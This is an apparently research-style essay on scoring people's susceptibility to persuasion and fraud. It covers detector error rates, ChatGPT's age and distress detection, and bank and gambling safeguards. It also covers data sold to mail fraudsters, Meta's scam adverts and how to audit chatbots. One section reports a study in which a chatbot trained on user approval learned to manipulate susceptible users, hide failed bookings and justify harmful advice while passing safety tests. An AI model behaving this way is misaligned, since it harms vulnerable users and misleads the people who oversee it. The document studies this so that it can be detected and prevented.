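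A vulnerable person whom the detector misses gets no help, and may take the lack of a warning as a sign that nothing is wrong. The harm to someone it wrongly flags depends on the response. A warning takes a few seconds to read, while a frozen payment could make them lose a house they were trying to buy. If the company requires a higher score before it acts, it will wrongly flag fewer people but miss more vulnerable ones. The table also includes a stricter version of the detector, which catches 60% of vulnerable people and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, and the option of protecting everyone.

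| Who gets the safeguard | Vulnerable people reached | Other people affected | Extra other people affected per extra vulnerable person reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the stricter detector | 12,000 | 9,800 | 0.8 |
| Flagged by the original detector | 16,000 | 49,000 | 9.8 |
| Everyone | 20,000 | 980,000 | 233 |

Moving from the stricter detector to the original one is worthwhile only if the average benefit to a vulnerable person is about ten times the average burden on someone else. Extending the safeguard to everyone requires a benefit 233 times the burden. A one-line warning might meet that condition, but a three-day delay on every payment almost certainly wouldn't.

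The benefit depends on how often the safeguard works. If it prevents harm to one in ten of the vulnerable people who get it, the original detector protects 1,600 people and inconveniences 49,000, or about 31 for each person protected.

Human review can remove many of the false alarms. If reviewers dismiss 90% of them and also dismiss 5% of the flagged vulnerable people, 15,200 vulnerable people and 4,900 others remain, so about three-quarters of the remaining flags are correct. But staff have to review 65,000 cases, and they can't identify the 4,000 vulnerable people the detector missed.

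Wrong flags also make the safeguard harder to test. Suppose the safeguard lowers the chance of harm among vulnerable people from 10% to 8%, and nobody else is at risk. Among everyone flagged, the rate falls only from about 2.5% to 2%. The company would need about 14,000 people in each arm of a trial for an 80% chance of detecting that difference, compared with about 3,200 if all of them were vulnerable.

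### Age prediction and distress detection

OpenAI uses a detector of this kind to identify ChatGPT users who are probably under 18. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists some of the signals, including the age a user gives, how long the account has existed, when the person is active and how they use the service over time. If the system estimates that a user may be under 18, ChatGPT restricts content such as romantic role play and depictions of self-harm. It also applies the restrictions when the estimate is uncertain, so that it misses fewer teenagers, although this restricts more adults by mistake.

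The announcement contains no error rates. The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the system had misclassified minors as adults in about 12% of cases, and that ChatGPT had about 100 million users under 18 each week. That would leave about 12 million minors in the adult version. If the system also wrongly flagged 5% of 900 million adults, it would put 45 million adults in the teen version, but about two-thirds of the people there would be minors. The flags would be right much more often than in the first example, mainly because 10% of users are under 18, while only 2% of users in that example were vulnerable.

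Adults placed in ChatGPT's teen version can prove their age through the verification company Persona. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes users who resented having to hand over a selfie video or official ID to correct a mistake they hadn't made. Adults can also be moved to the teen version after months in the adult one. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* says that predictions can change over time and that the company emails the users it moves.

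In August 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, which adds study features and further limits on how the chatbot behaves. The American watchdog group Common Sense Media tested it with over 4,000 prompts. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, reports that testers spent a week dropping hints such as middle-school homework and locker combinations in accounts registered to adults. The system never moved those accounts to the teen version, even after the testers wrote that they were 13. This suggests that a teenager who signs up as an adult could go without the teen version's protections for at least a week. The test doesn't give an error rate for real teenagers, because a week of role play may not produce the long-term patterns the system relies on.

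Parents who link their account to a teenager's are supposed to get an alert if the teenager seems to be in danger. In Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new linked accounts, but no alert arrived. Accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations did trigger four alerts. OpenAI told the Associated Press that most of the testing may have finished before the parental controls were fully active (ABC News, *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised*, 2026). Fowler replies that the controls take several hours to activate and that the testers saw failures well after that. Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI and other companies whose products it tests.

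OpenAI's objection applies less to the group's other findings, which are about what the chatbot wrote. When clinicians thought a prompt called for a crisis resource, the chatbot named a hotline in 33% of replies before the launch and 23% afterwards. Referrals to a specific kind of professional fell from 68% to 58%, although the chatbot more often suggested talking to a trusted adult. OpenAI could have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the teen version may not have caused these declines. Neither round measured whether teenagers were safer, which would require an experiment with real users.

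OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that adult users can name a friend or relative, whom the company may notify if its software and then its trained reviewers detect a serious risk of self-harm. According to heise's *ChatGPT introduces optional trusted contact for mental health crises*, the contact learns that self-harm came up but doesn't see the conversation. OpenAI aims to review each case in under an hour. Requiring a review before the alert makes sense because a false alarm could frighten a family and embarrass the user.

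More false alarms are acceptable when the response is gentler. ChatGPT also uses "safety summaries", which help it notice risks that emerge over several conversations. In OpenAI's internal tests of everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the summaries. But a classifier may still miss the people it is meant to protect. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* says that when harmful content isn't blocked, it is usually because the classifier underestimated how serious the content was. The company's remedy was to adjust the thresholds, which usually means more false alarms.

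### Banks and gambling companies

Banks can often protect customers by responding to a suspicious payment, without making a lasting judgement about who is gullible. British banks check whether the name a customer types matches the name on the receiving account, and warn the customer if it doesn't. If they reasonably suspect fraud, they can hold a payment for up to 72 hours longer than usual, and staff who think a customer in a branch is being defrauded can call the police. An estimate of persuadability could still help a bank decide which customers to ring during a delay, provided it has tested whether those calls work.

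Gambling companies look for "markers of harm" in their customers' behaviour. Britain's Gambling Commission requires them to monitor signs such as how much people spend, how long they play and how their habits change. Companies may then send the customer a message, limit their stakes or stop sending them offers.

A company that uses these markers to predict which customers will ask to be blocked from gambling has built a propensity model. Such a model may not identify the customers a phone call would help.

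A fall in spending after a message is also weak evidence that the message worked. If the company flags customers after an unusually heavy week, their betting will probably fall anyway because of regression to the mean. To measure the message's effect, the company could send one of two messages at random, or randomly vary how soon it contacts people whose markers are mild.

Britain also limits stakes on online slot machines to £5 a spin, or £2 for customers aged 18 to 24. The lower limit will restrict many young adults who are no more vulnerable than older customers, but operators need only a date of birth to apply it.

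### Protections that need no score

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a warning that a company could show to everyone. The researchers randomly chose which of their 3,208 American participants would see it before talking to a chatbot that tried to change their views. The warning was a short paragraph explaining that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, and that someone may have prompted them to persuade or manipulate. In one experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing with GPT-4.1. In the other, 1,216 discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5.

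Orchinik and Rand estimate that warnings reduced the change in people's views by 48% (interval 37% to 60%). Overall trust in generative AI fell by 0.8 points out of 100, which could be chance. Some people in the second experiment also learned which side the chatbot would argue, but this made almost no difference (a reduction of 3.5 points compared with 3.2).

The 48% estimate depends on how the researchers averaged the results. When they averaged points instead of percentages, the warnings reduced the change by 2.1 points, about a quarter of the average 8.4-point change among people who saw no warning. The results differ because the two methods weight the topics differently, and people moved much further on some topics than on others. Some of the 8.4 points was probably regression to the mean, which a warning can't prevent, so the warnings may have reduced actual persuasion by more than either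 figure suggests.

The researchers measured views straight after the conversation, so the protection may fade. They also leave open whether the warning would make people resist honest advice. The effect was similar across topics but may have varied across people, so a warning that works on average could still do little for those most at risk.

A longer lesson may also help. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) tested a roughly 15-minute exercise in which people play the part of a language model in training. It lowered the odds that an AI would persuade them and improved their AI literacy, but the improvement in literacy didn't explain the protection. People with higher literacy scores were no harder to persuade, so those scores would be a poor way to decide who needs the lesson.

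Other researchers have tried warning people during the conversation. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, had 150 people use a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and prepare a work presentation. At ten set points, the chatbot used a manipulative technique, such as flattering the user or describing a worse, more expensive hotel more warmly than the alternative. In two of the five groups, a cartoon dog barked when a separate model detected manipulation.

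| What participants got | Followed the chatbot's steering | Manipulative messages they flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| A briefing beforehand | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| A briefing and a writing exercise | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| An alert they could dismiss | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| An alert that required a written reply | 63.0% | 0.7% |

Only the dismissible alert had a statistically significant effect on people's choices, cutting the share who chose the worse hotel from 50% to 13%. With 30 people in each group, the 6-point gap between this alert and a briefing is close to its standard error, so the study can't establish that the alert is better. The study also measured only how often people followed manipulative suggestions, so an alert that made them refuse every suggestion would have scored just as well.

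People who did well on a test of spotting misinformation flagged more manipulative messages, but they followed the chatbot about as often as everyone else. The test would therefore be a poor way for a company to decide which users to protect.

False alarms would be a bigger problem in everyday use. The dismissible alerts flagged 8.7 of the 10 messages per person that the researchers had scripted as manipulative and 4.1 of the 18 scripted as ordinary, so about two-thirds of alerts were right. If only 1% of a chatbot's messages were manipulative and the error rates stayed the same, about 4% of alerts would be right, and users would probably learn to ignore them.

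Smith, Rogers and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* by reading the chatbot's plans. They took a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim from Shen and colleagues' study and adapted it to choose a tactic before writing each reply. An interface called DISARM then labelled the manipulative replies and let users open an explanation of the tactic and the hidden aim. Among 488 people seeking advice, those who saw the labels moved 78% less towards the chatbot's aim than those who didn't.

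That result shows what nearly perfect detection could achieve. Outsiders can't read a chatbot's plans, and the researchers' attempt to detect manipulation from the text alone failed. Two of them labelled 100 replies and agreed only moderately, scoring between 0.35 and 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model's agreement with them was between 0.01 and 0.11. The classifier in AI Watchdog had an easier task because the chatbot in that study used blatant techniques, such as claiming to remember the smell of fresh bread. An AI company could build something like DISARM for its own models, but a company that wanted to manipulate its users wouldn't.

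A company can also limit what its model does with all users. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a change to ChatGPT's default model, made with more than 170 mental health experts, that reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65% to 80%. The model still has to recognise distress in a conversation, but it doesn't need a score for each user. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that in OpenAI's tests, the share of responses that followed the company's rules rose from 77% to 91% for suicide and from 27% to 92% for psychosis.

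OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* says that the company built its new mental health tests around cases its existing models handled badly, so the error rates don't represent ordinary use. Choosing cases this way also favours the newer model, because a model with different weaknesses would score better on them even if it were no safer overall.

### Paternalism, stigma and surveillance

Some people would object to protective profiling even if the detector made no mistakes, partly because it is paternalistic. A company that blocks a payment or a bet overrides an adult's choice for that adult's own good. This objection is easiest to answer for fraud, because the customer doesn't want to pay a thief and a delay gives them time to do what they would have done if they had known the facts. It is much harder to answer for a gambler who understands the odds and wants to keep playing.

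Letting people choose a safeguard in advance, as Trusted Contact does, answers most of the objection. But it leaves out people who don't think they are at risk, and they may need a safeguard most. For them, a company can match its response to its confidence in the estimate, warning anyone it flags but imposing a delay only after someone has reviewed the case.

A label such as "vulnerable" can also carry a stigma, and in the example of 1,000,000 users it would be wrong about three-quarters of the people who got it. Staff might talk down to them or decide they can't be trusted with credit. Li and colleagues warn against diagnosing users from their conversations alone. Companies can avoid much of the stigma by acting on events that could happen to anyone, such as a large payment to a new account. Keeping the label secret is worse, because people can't correct a mistake they don't know about.

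Detection also requires surveillance, and Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a survey in which 82% of people considered their chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive. Checking conversations for danger creates a new record of who is easy to influence, which others could use to exploit them. This is a risk even if the check itself adds little intrusion, given that AI companies already store conversations and banks already watch payments for fraud. People who are wrongly flagged can also have to provide more data, like the adults who must send a selfie to leave the teen version of ChatGPT.

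Poonsiriwong and colleagues suggest running the detector on the user's device. They chose a model that anyone can download for this reason, although their prototype still sent conversations to a server they controlled. A detector on the device could warn a user without sending the company anything. To alert a parent or delay a payment, it would have to share at least some of what it had found.

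## How susceptible people are singled out for exploitation

Records of which people are easy to influence are worth money to anyone who wants to exploit them, and American mail fraudsters bought such records for years. But people can also be exploited without a list, and even without anyone intending it. An advertising system can send more scam adverts to people who clicked on earlier ones, and a chatbot trained on users' approval can learn to behave badly only with the users who reward it for doing so.

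### Lists sold to mail fraudsters

Epsilon, one of the world's largest marketing companies, held data on millions of American households and used models to find people likely to respond to a client's mailings. In the US Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021), the company admitted that employees in one of its units had knowingly sold consumer data to fraudsters between 2008 and 2017. Some of these clients sent letters telling recipients they had won a large prize and only needed to pay a small fee to collect it. Others sold psychic services through mass-produced letters that they presented as personal.

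Employees called the people who received such letters "opportunity seekers". Many of these recipients were elderly and vulnerable. After a federal court stopped one astrology scheme in November 2014, the unit used data on that scheme's victims to build models for other fraudulent clients. It also sold fraudsters data from legitimate clients, including charities, so donating to a charity could put someone on a fraudster's list. The fraudsters' business also helped Epsilon model better lists for its legitimate clients.

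The unit brought in only about 1% of Epsilon's revenue, but it sold data on more than 30 million people to fraudulent schemes. Epsilon agreed to pay $150 million, including $127.5 million for victims. A second company, KBM Group, made similar admissions in 2021, according to the US Department of Justice's *Consumer Data Victim Compensation*. Its proposed settlement was $42 million, including $33.5 million for victims. The department later reported that $122 million of Epsilon's money had gone back to more than 200,000 people, or about $600 each.

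In the US Department of Justice's *Marketing Company Agrees to Pay $150 Million for Facilitating Elder Fraud Schemes*, the official Brian Boynton described the people on the lists as those "most susceptible" to the schemes. That is plausible, but the admitted facts include no response rates or comparison with a random list. One sweepstakes client bought 5,000 names in May 2017 and obtained another 24,000 that summer, which suggests that the first mailing was profitable but doesn't show how much the modelling contributed to that. The large share of elderly victims may partly reflect who received the letters.

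Epsilon's models predicted who would respond to a letter, which can be a different group from the people whose behaviour the letter would change. In this kind of fraud the two groups are the same, because nobody pays to collect an imaginary prize without first hearing about it. A fraudster can therefore rank people by persuadability without a randomised experiment, using only a record of who paid last time. A bank deciding whom to warn can't rely on such a record, because it has to test whether its warnings work.

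### Gamblers who lose heavily

Exploitation is harder to establish when the product is legal. In the English case RTM v Bonne Terre, an anonymous former problem gambler sued the company behind Sky Betting and Gaming over its marketing to him between 2017 and early 2019. The company sent him an average of two marketing emails a day, according to the UK Human Rights Blog's *Gambling with Consent* (2025).

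Computer Weekly's *High Court* describes evidence that a gambling company kept about 500 continuously updated data points on each customer and used propensity models in its marketing. The models classified one man as a "high-value" customer. The company had a system for stopping marketing to people at risk, but he never triggered it. The judge found that its financial thresholds were too high for someone of his modest means to reach, even when he was gambling all the money he could get. The company's witnesses accepted that some of its most attractive customers might be among those most at risk.

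A model can single out vulnerable people without measuring vulnerability. If it ranks customers by how much they are likely to spend, people who cannot stop gambling will tend to rank higher, because they spend more than they would if they could stop.

In January 2025, the High Court ruled that the marketing was unlawful because the man's gambling problem had impaired his consent. The Court of Appeal unanimously overturned that ruling in *RTM v Bonne Terre Limited & Anor* (2026). It held that consent depends on what a customer outwardly does, such as ticking a box, and not on the customer's state of mind or vulnerability. The court also found that the company had built his profile mainly from his transactions, and that there was no evidence it used cookies to personalise its emails. His separate claims that the company used his data unfairly remain undecided. In September 2026, the Supreme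 Court gave him permission to appeal on some of his grounds (*Hestview Limited and another (Respondents) v RTM (Appellant)*, 2026).

The evidence shows that a company's models selected a man for more marketing while his gambling was out of control, but not that the company chose him because he was vulnerable. The trial judge did not find that the company had grounds to know about his problem, and the data regulator, in a separate investigation, found no evidence that the company deliberately targeted vulnerable gamblers.

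The man also says the marketing made him gamble and lose more. The courts have not yet decided what compensation, if any, he should get. Even a randomised trial of the company's marketing would show only the average effect on customers like him, not how much he himself lost because of the emails.

Another gambler, a property tycoon named Mr Gibson, sued the betting exchange Betfair to recover more than £1.4 million in losses, arguing that it should have recognised him as a problem gambler and barred him. The High Court rejected every part of his claim (Clifford Chance, 2025). The barristers at Gough Square Chambers (2026) report that the Court of Appeal also dismissed a gambler's claim of this kind because the operator had not breached the Gambling Commission's code. A company may therefore have no duty in negligence to identify the customers it is harming, even if it collects enough data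 to identify its best ones.

### Facebook and insecure teenagers

In 2017, the newspaper *The Australian* reported on a leaked document in which Facebook executives described the company's analysis of young users' moods to an advertiser. According to the newspaper, they said Facebook could work out when teenagers as young as 14 felt insecure, worthless or in need of a confidence boost. Facebook replied that it had no tools for targeting people by their emotional state. It said the analysis was meant to help marketers understand how people express themselves, used anonymous and aggregated data, and had never been used to target adverts.

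If Facebook's account is right, the document describes an analysis that could have supported exploitation, but doesn't show that any occurred. The analysis also doesn't establish that insecure teenagers are more persuadable, because insecurity is only a proxy for persuadability. Moods pass, so a list of insecure teenagers would soon be out of date, but a system that detects moods as they occur could use them to time adverts.

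Advertisers can sometimes reach vulnerable people without analysing their emotions. *Microtargeted propaganda by foreign actors* (Ó Fathaigh, Dobber and colleagues, 2021) explains that advertisers can target people who visit particular websites, forums or Facebook groups. Membership of a support group could then serve as a proxy for the problem its members share.

### Scam adverts that follow a click

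Online platforms usually choose each user's adverts by predicting which ones that user will respond to. Horwitz and Tham, reporters at the news agency Reuters, obtained internal documents from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. They reported in November 2025 that people who click on scam adverts are likely to see more of them, because Meta's system treats a click as a sign of interest.

An invented example shows how quickly this can concentrate scams on susceptible people. Suppose 20,000 of a platform's 1,000,000 users click on 10% of the scam adverts they see, and everyone else clicks on 1%. The platform shows each user one scam advert, then shows ten more to everyone who clicked.

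| | Susceptible users | Other users | Susceptible share |
|---|---|---|---|
| See the first advert | 20,000 | 980,000 | 2% |
| Click on it and see ten more | 2,000 | 9,800 | 17% |
| Clicks on the ten further adverts | 2,000 | 980 | 67% |

After one round of personalisation, two-thirds of the new clicks come from 2% of the users. This happens without anyone at the platform defining a vulnerable group or the scammer asking for one. It also doesn't require data on why these people click, which could be loneliness, debt or unfamiliarity with the internet.

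Meta's enforcement rules let many suspected scammers keep advertising. According to the Reuters report, as reprinted by the Gulf Times, Meta bans an advertiser only if its software is at least 95% certain of fraud. When the software is less certain, Meta charges suspected advertisers more to discourage them. If the software's estimates are accurate, 90 of every 100 advertisers it rates as 90% likely to be fraudulent are scammers, but all 100 can keep advertising if they pay more. The higher price may discourage some, but a scammer whose adverts reach unusually responsive people can more easily afford it.

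Meta's spokesman Andy Stone told Reuters that the documents gave a selective and distorted view of the company's approach. Meta had estimated internally that scams and other prohibited adverts would bring in 10.1% of its 2024 revenue, a figure Stone called "rough and overly-inclusive". Meta told the consumer group Which? (2025) that users' reports of scam adverts had fallen by more than 50% in 15 months, and that it had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam advert content so far in 2025.

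Those totals don't show what happened to the people who click most. Reports of scams could halve across the platform while a small group sees as many as before, especially since someone who believes an advert has no reason to report it. The passages Reuters published also don't include the number of extra scam adverts that follow a click or the amount that repeat clickers lose.

Several lawsuits may produce more evidence. Rhode Island sued Meta in October 2026, alleging that the company profited from scam adverts and helped to create them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads*). Plaintiffs in a proposed class action allege that people who had already lost money were shown adverts from fraudsters offering to recover it (Richards, 2026, *Meta steered crypto scam victims toward fake recovery ads*). In another case, Meta has argued that its terms of service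 don't promise the "impossible task" of shielding every user from misleading content (MediaPost, 2026, *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit*).

### Chatbots trained on users' approval

Chatbot developers can train their models on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tests what happens when some users approve of replies that are bad for them.

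The researchers used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce replies that earn a reward. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. The researchers trained the chatbot on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings, collected new conversations with the updated version, and repeated the process until the ratings stopped improving.

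They tried four kinds of conversation, at first with users who all rewarded harmful behaviour.

| Conversation | Situation | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | The user wants support for a harmful habit | To encourage the habit |
| Booking help | The booking tool fails, but the user can't see this | To hide the failure or discourage the trip |
| Advice | The user is unsure about trying something harmful | To leave out the drawbacks |
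| Politics | The question reveals the user's opinion | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

The chatbot learned these behaviours within a few rounds of training. Williams and colleagues then made the therapy-style conversations more realistic by having only some users reward encouragement of harmful habits. These users' background descriptions suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the other users were independent and preferred sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful habits while behaving properly with everyone else. It still learned to do this when the descriptions didn't identify the susceptible users as gullible.

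If every user gives a thumbs-up to the kind of reply they prefer, a chatbot that gives everyone sound advice gets approval from 98% of users, and one that encourages everyone gets it from 2%. A chatbot that tells the two groups apart and replies accordingly gets it from 100%. Exploiting the susceptible users adds only 2 percentage points of reward, but reinforcement learning keeps optimizing for such gains.

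Strictly, the experiment showed that the chatbot singled out users by their approval, not by how easily they could be persuaded. The susceptible users in the therapy-style conversations already wanted to continue their habits, and the researchers measured what the chatbot wrote, not whether it changed what anyone did. The advice conversations came closer to measuring persuasion, because training greatly increased the share of simulated users who chose the harmful action. But all the users in that test rewarded the chatbot if the action went well, which Williams and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic.

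### Attempts to prevent it

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing standard safety examples into the training data. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when these examples made up 75% of the data.

They also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before each round of training. They tried giving it a general instruction, a written set of principles or a five-point scale of harm, and in a fourth version they used the conversations it flagged as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly the best, and their benefits didn't reliably add up when they were combined.

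In the booking conversations, filtering stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to steer users away from booking at all, which the filter was less likely to catch. In the therapy-style and political conversations, the filter removed most of the openly harmful examples, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

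The researchers ran standard public tests for sycophancy and toxic language, which missed much of the problem. Scores often barely changed even when all the training users had rewarded harm. When only 2% had, the scores were no different from the original model's. Adding safety examples made the chatbot look better on these tests without making it much safer for susceptible users.

Reading the chatbot's reasoning would not have been a reliable check either. When the researchers let a model trained with 10% susceptible users write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

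### Evidence beyond the simulation

Real people may give fainter and less consistent signs of what they will reward than simulated ones, which could make them harder to target. Williams and colleagues did not test real users, partly because it would be expensive and could be unethical. They found that harmful behaviour also increased in Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters, so the problem isn't limited to one small model. All of these models are now old. More capable ones might pick up subtler cues about a user, but they might also be better at recognising harm.

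Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human approval made models better at convincing real people that wrong answers were right. The models had little information about these evaluators, so they could learn what misleads people in general but not which individuals are easiest to mislead. A chatbot that stores information about its users has much more data for identifying those individuals.

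In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made ChatGPT excessively flattering. The company said the update had added real users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, which had probably weakened the signals that kept flattery in check. The update had done well in standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users, although some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The episode shows that training on users' approval can make a widely used chatbot behave harmfully, but not that the chatbot treated susceptible users worse than others. The flattery was common enough for people to notice quickly, and they might have missed it if it had affected only 2% of users.

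### Auditing differences between users

Suppose one chatbot gives harmful advice in 1% of its conversations with every kind of user. Another gives it in 50% of its conversations with the susceptible 2% of users and in none of its conversations with anyone else. Both have an average rate of 1%, so a test of average behaviour can't distinguish them. A developer might accept the first chatbot after weighing its benefits, but probably wouldn't accept the second.

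Testing more conversations at random is an inefficient way to find the difference. A random sample of 1,000 would include only about 20 with susceptible users. Even if the auditor found no harmful advice in those 20, the true rate among susceptible users could be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. If the auditor instead split the same 1,000 conversations into 500 with susceptible users and 500 with others, finding no harmful advice among the susceptible users would lower that upper limit to 0.6%.

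The most direct audit gives a chatbot the same request many times and randomly varies what it is told about the user. In this randomised experiment, the user's description is the treatment and the chatbot's behaviour is the outcome. Williams and colleagues illustrated the problem with two conversations that differed only in the user's character traits. Auditors can invent the users, so they don't have to compile a list of real vulnerable people.

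Auditors may not know which descriptions of a user change a chatbot's behavior. A test that varies only whether the user is described as "gullible" could miss a chatbot that responds to age, debt or a habit of writing late at night. Testing dozens of characteristics will turn up some differences by chance, so auditors should use new conversations to retest any group that the chatbot seems to treat differently.

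The test conversations also have to resemble those in training. Williams and colleagues think the public tests failed because they didn't contain the cues that triggered the harmful behaviour. They conclude that only the company training the model can properly check its behaviour on the conversations it learned from. Outsiders can test the finished product, but their tests are less likely to include the right cues. Someone also has to judge which replies are harmful, and the language models used as judges in the study often missed the subtler cases.

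For advertising, a regulator could set up test accounts with identical profiles and have a random half click on a scam advert. It could then compare how many scam adverts each half sees over the next month, which would measure how a click changes what Meta's system shows people. Platforms could run the same test more cheaply with their own records, by randomly excluding some clicks on suspected scams from the data used to personalise adverts.

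Some differences in treatment are appropriate. A chatbot should respond differently to someone in distress, and a bank may rightly delay one customer's payment but not another's. Identical treatment can also be harmful, as in the gambling case, where a spending threshold that applies equally to every customer may protect a rich gambler but not a poor one, who can lose everything without reaching it. The auditor therefore has to compare how the groups fare, not just whether they get the same response.

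## Deciding whether to make the estimate and who may use it

An auditor can test a chatbot on invented users, but a bank deciding whose payment to delay needs information about its real customers. It could score each customer for susceptibility, or score no one and protect everyone equally. A sceptic would say the choice matters little, because the scores would be too weak to help or harm many people.

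### Three positions

One reason to make the scores is that susceptible people can be exploited without them. Mail fraudsters used records of who had paid before, and Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned which users to exploit from their approval alone. A company that refuses to measure susceptibility prevents neither, and it may not notice the damage, because an average across all users can hide serious harm to 2% of them. Some safeguards are also too burdensome to apply to everyone. Without an estimate of who is at risk, a bank has to delay every customer's payments or nobody's. Shen and colleagues describe the goal of their research as protective. They want developers to audit how far chatbots shift people's beliefs, because checks for manipulative wording miss this.

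People who prefer to protect everyone the same way can reply that a company can't leak, sell or misuse a score it never made. Donors to the charities in Epsilon's database did not expect fraudsters to get their details, and a company that keeps its promises today may have new owners in five years. Vulnerability also comes and goes. Almost anyone can become easier to defraud after a bereavement or a frightening diagnosis, and a universal safeguard is already in place when that happens. Orchinik and Rand's short warning made people harder to persuade without using any data about them. Another objection is that nobody should have to let a company rank them by how easily they give in, even if no harm follows.

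Sceptics point out that most attempts to find persuadable individuals have done poorly. Political campaigns have not shown that they can do it reliably, and trials of chatbots have done little better. If persuadability scores are this poor, a company that uses them for protection will mostly protect the wrong people, and a criminal who buys them will waste money. On this view, both sides of the debate would do better to worry about whether the chatbot's claims are true and whether the adverts are scams.

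### Where they disagree

Part of the disagreement is about how accurate the scores could become. The sceptic's case is strong for strangers and single messages, but weaker for people whose responses a company has measured many times, like the customers in the text-message campaigns that Ebbes and colleagues studied. A long randomised trial could settle much of the question for chatbots.

Persuasion can be harmful even when its effects on individual users are hard to predict. In Shen and colleagues' study, a harmful hidden aim roughly doubled the odds that a user would move towards the belief it promoted, even though nobody could predict with much confidence which users would move furthest.

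Another factual question is how much misuse a company prevents by refusing to make the scores. Fraudsters already trade lists of past victims, so a bank's refusal may do little to stop them. A chatbot developer's refusal may prevent more, because only the developer has years of users' private conversations. It also matters whether safeguards applied to everyone work for the people most at risk. An average can't show this, but a randomised trial that reports results separately for older, indebted or recently bereaved people would help, and it needs no susceptibility scores.

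Better evidence wouldn't settle moral questions such as how many people a company may inconvenience to protect one person, or whether it may score adults for their own good without asking them.

The third moral question is whether a company that could have identified the customers it was harming is to blame for not looking. English courts have so far rejected gamblers' negligence claims of this kind. Someone who thinks companies have a duty to look will find it hard to accept a policy of never measuring susceptibility.

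### One score, two uses

In the earlier example of a detector, about 25% of the people it flagged were vulnerable, about twelve times the 2% rate among all users. A fraudster who calls everyone on the list wastes three calls in four and loses only the price of those calls, whereas a bank that delays everyone's payments restricts 49,000 people who were in no danger.

Because of this difference, a score that is too weak to use for protection can still be good enough for fraud. Suppose a fraudulent call costs £1 to make and brings in an average of £20 from a vulnerable person and nothing from anyone else. A payment delay saves each vulnerable person £10 on average but costs everyone else £1 in inconvenience. A warning saves each vulnerable person £2 on average and costs everyone else 5p. The table includes a weaker detector, which catches 40% of vulnerable people and wrongly flags 10% of the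 rest. The last two columns assume every user would get one fraudulent call.

| People on the list | Share who are vulnerable | Fraudster's profit from ringing them | Net benefit of delaying their payments | Net benefit of warning them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000,000 users | 2% | −£600,000 | −£780,000 | −£9,000 |
| 106,000 flagged by the weaker detector | 7.5% | £54,000 | −£18,000 | £11,100 |
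| 65,000 flagged by the original detector | 25% | £255,000 | £111,000 | £29,550 |

With the weaker detector, a fraudster can profit from a fraud that would otherwise lose money. A bank that uses the same detector to delay payments does more harm than good, but it can still use it to decide whom to warn. A bank with a poor score should therefore use it only for gentle safeguards, and should protect it as carefully as a good one.

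The list's value to a criminal also depends on the cost of a call. If automated calls cost 1p each, the fraudster makes £390,000 by ringing everyone but only about £319,000 by ringing just the people the original detector flags, so he doesn't need a list. He might still want one to avoid attention, because people who see through the call may report it. As AI makes conversation cheaper, a leaked list will probably matter less for mass fraud and more for schemes that need a skilled human caller or must go unnoticed.

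The protector also has some advantages. A bank can see its customers' payments and test its warnings at random, while a fraudster mostly learns who paid. The bank also controls the product, so it can delay a transfer without persuading anyone. Regulators can inspect the bank's records and punish it for misusing them, but they have much less power over people outside their jurisdiction. Ó Fathaigh and colleagues point out that domestic political parties mostly obey the rules on targeting, whereas foreign propagandists have less reason to.

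But these advantages belong to the company that runs the product, which may be the one exploiting users. A bank that has to refund stolen money has a reason to use its data to protect customers. A gambling company earns more when customers lose heavily, so its better data and control of the product could increase the harm.

### Choices for a company that might make the score

A company should first check whether it needs to score each person. In the example above, if the warning cost other people less than about 0.9p each, showing it to everyone would do more good than using either list. Checks on suspicious payments, or safeguards that customers choose in advance, may also be enough. Individual scores are hard to replace only when the safeguard is burdensome and nothing else reveals the danger.

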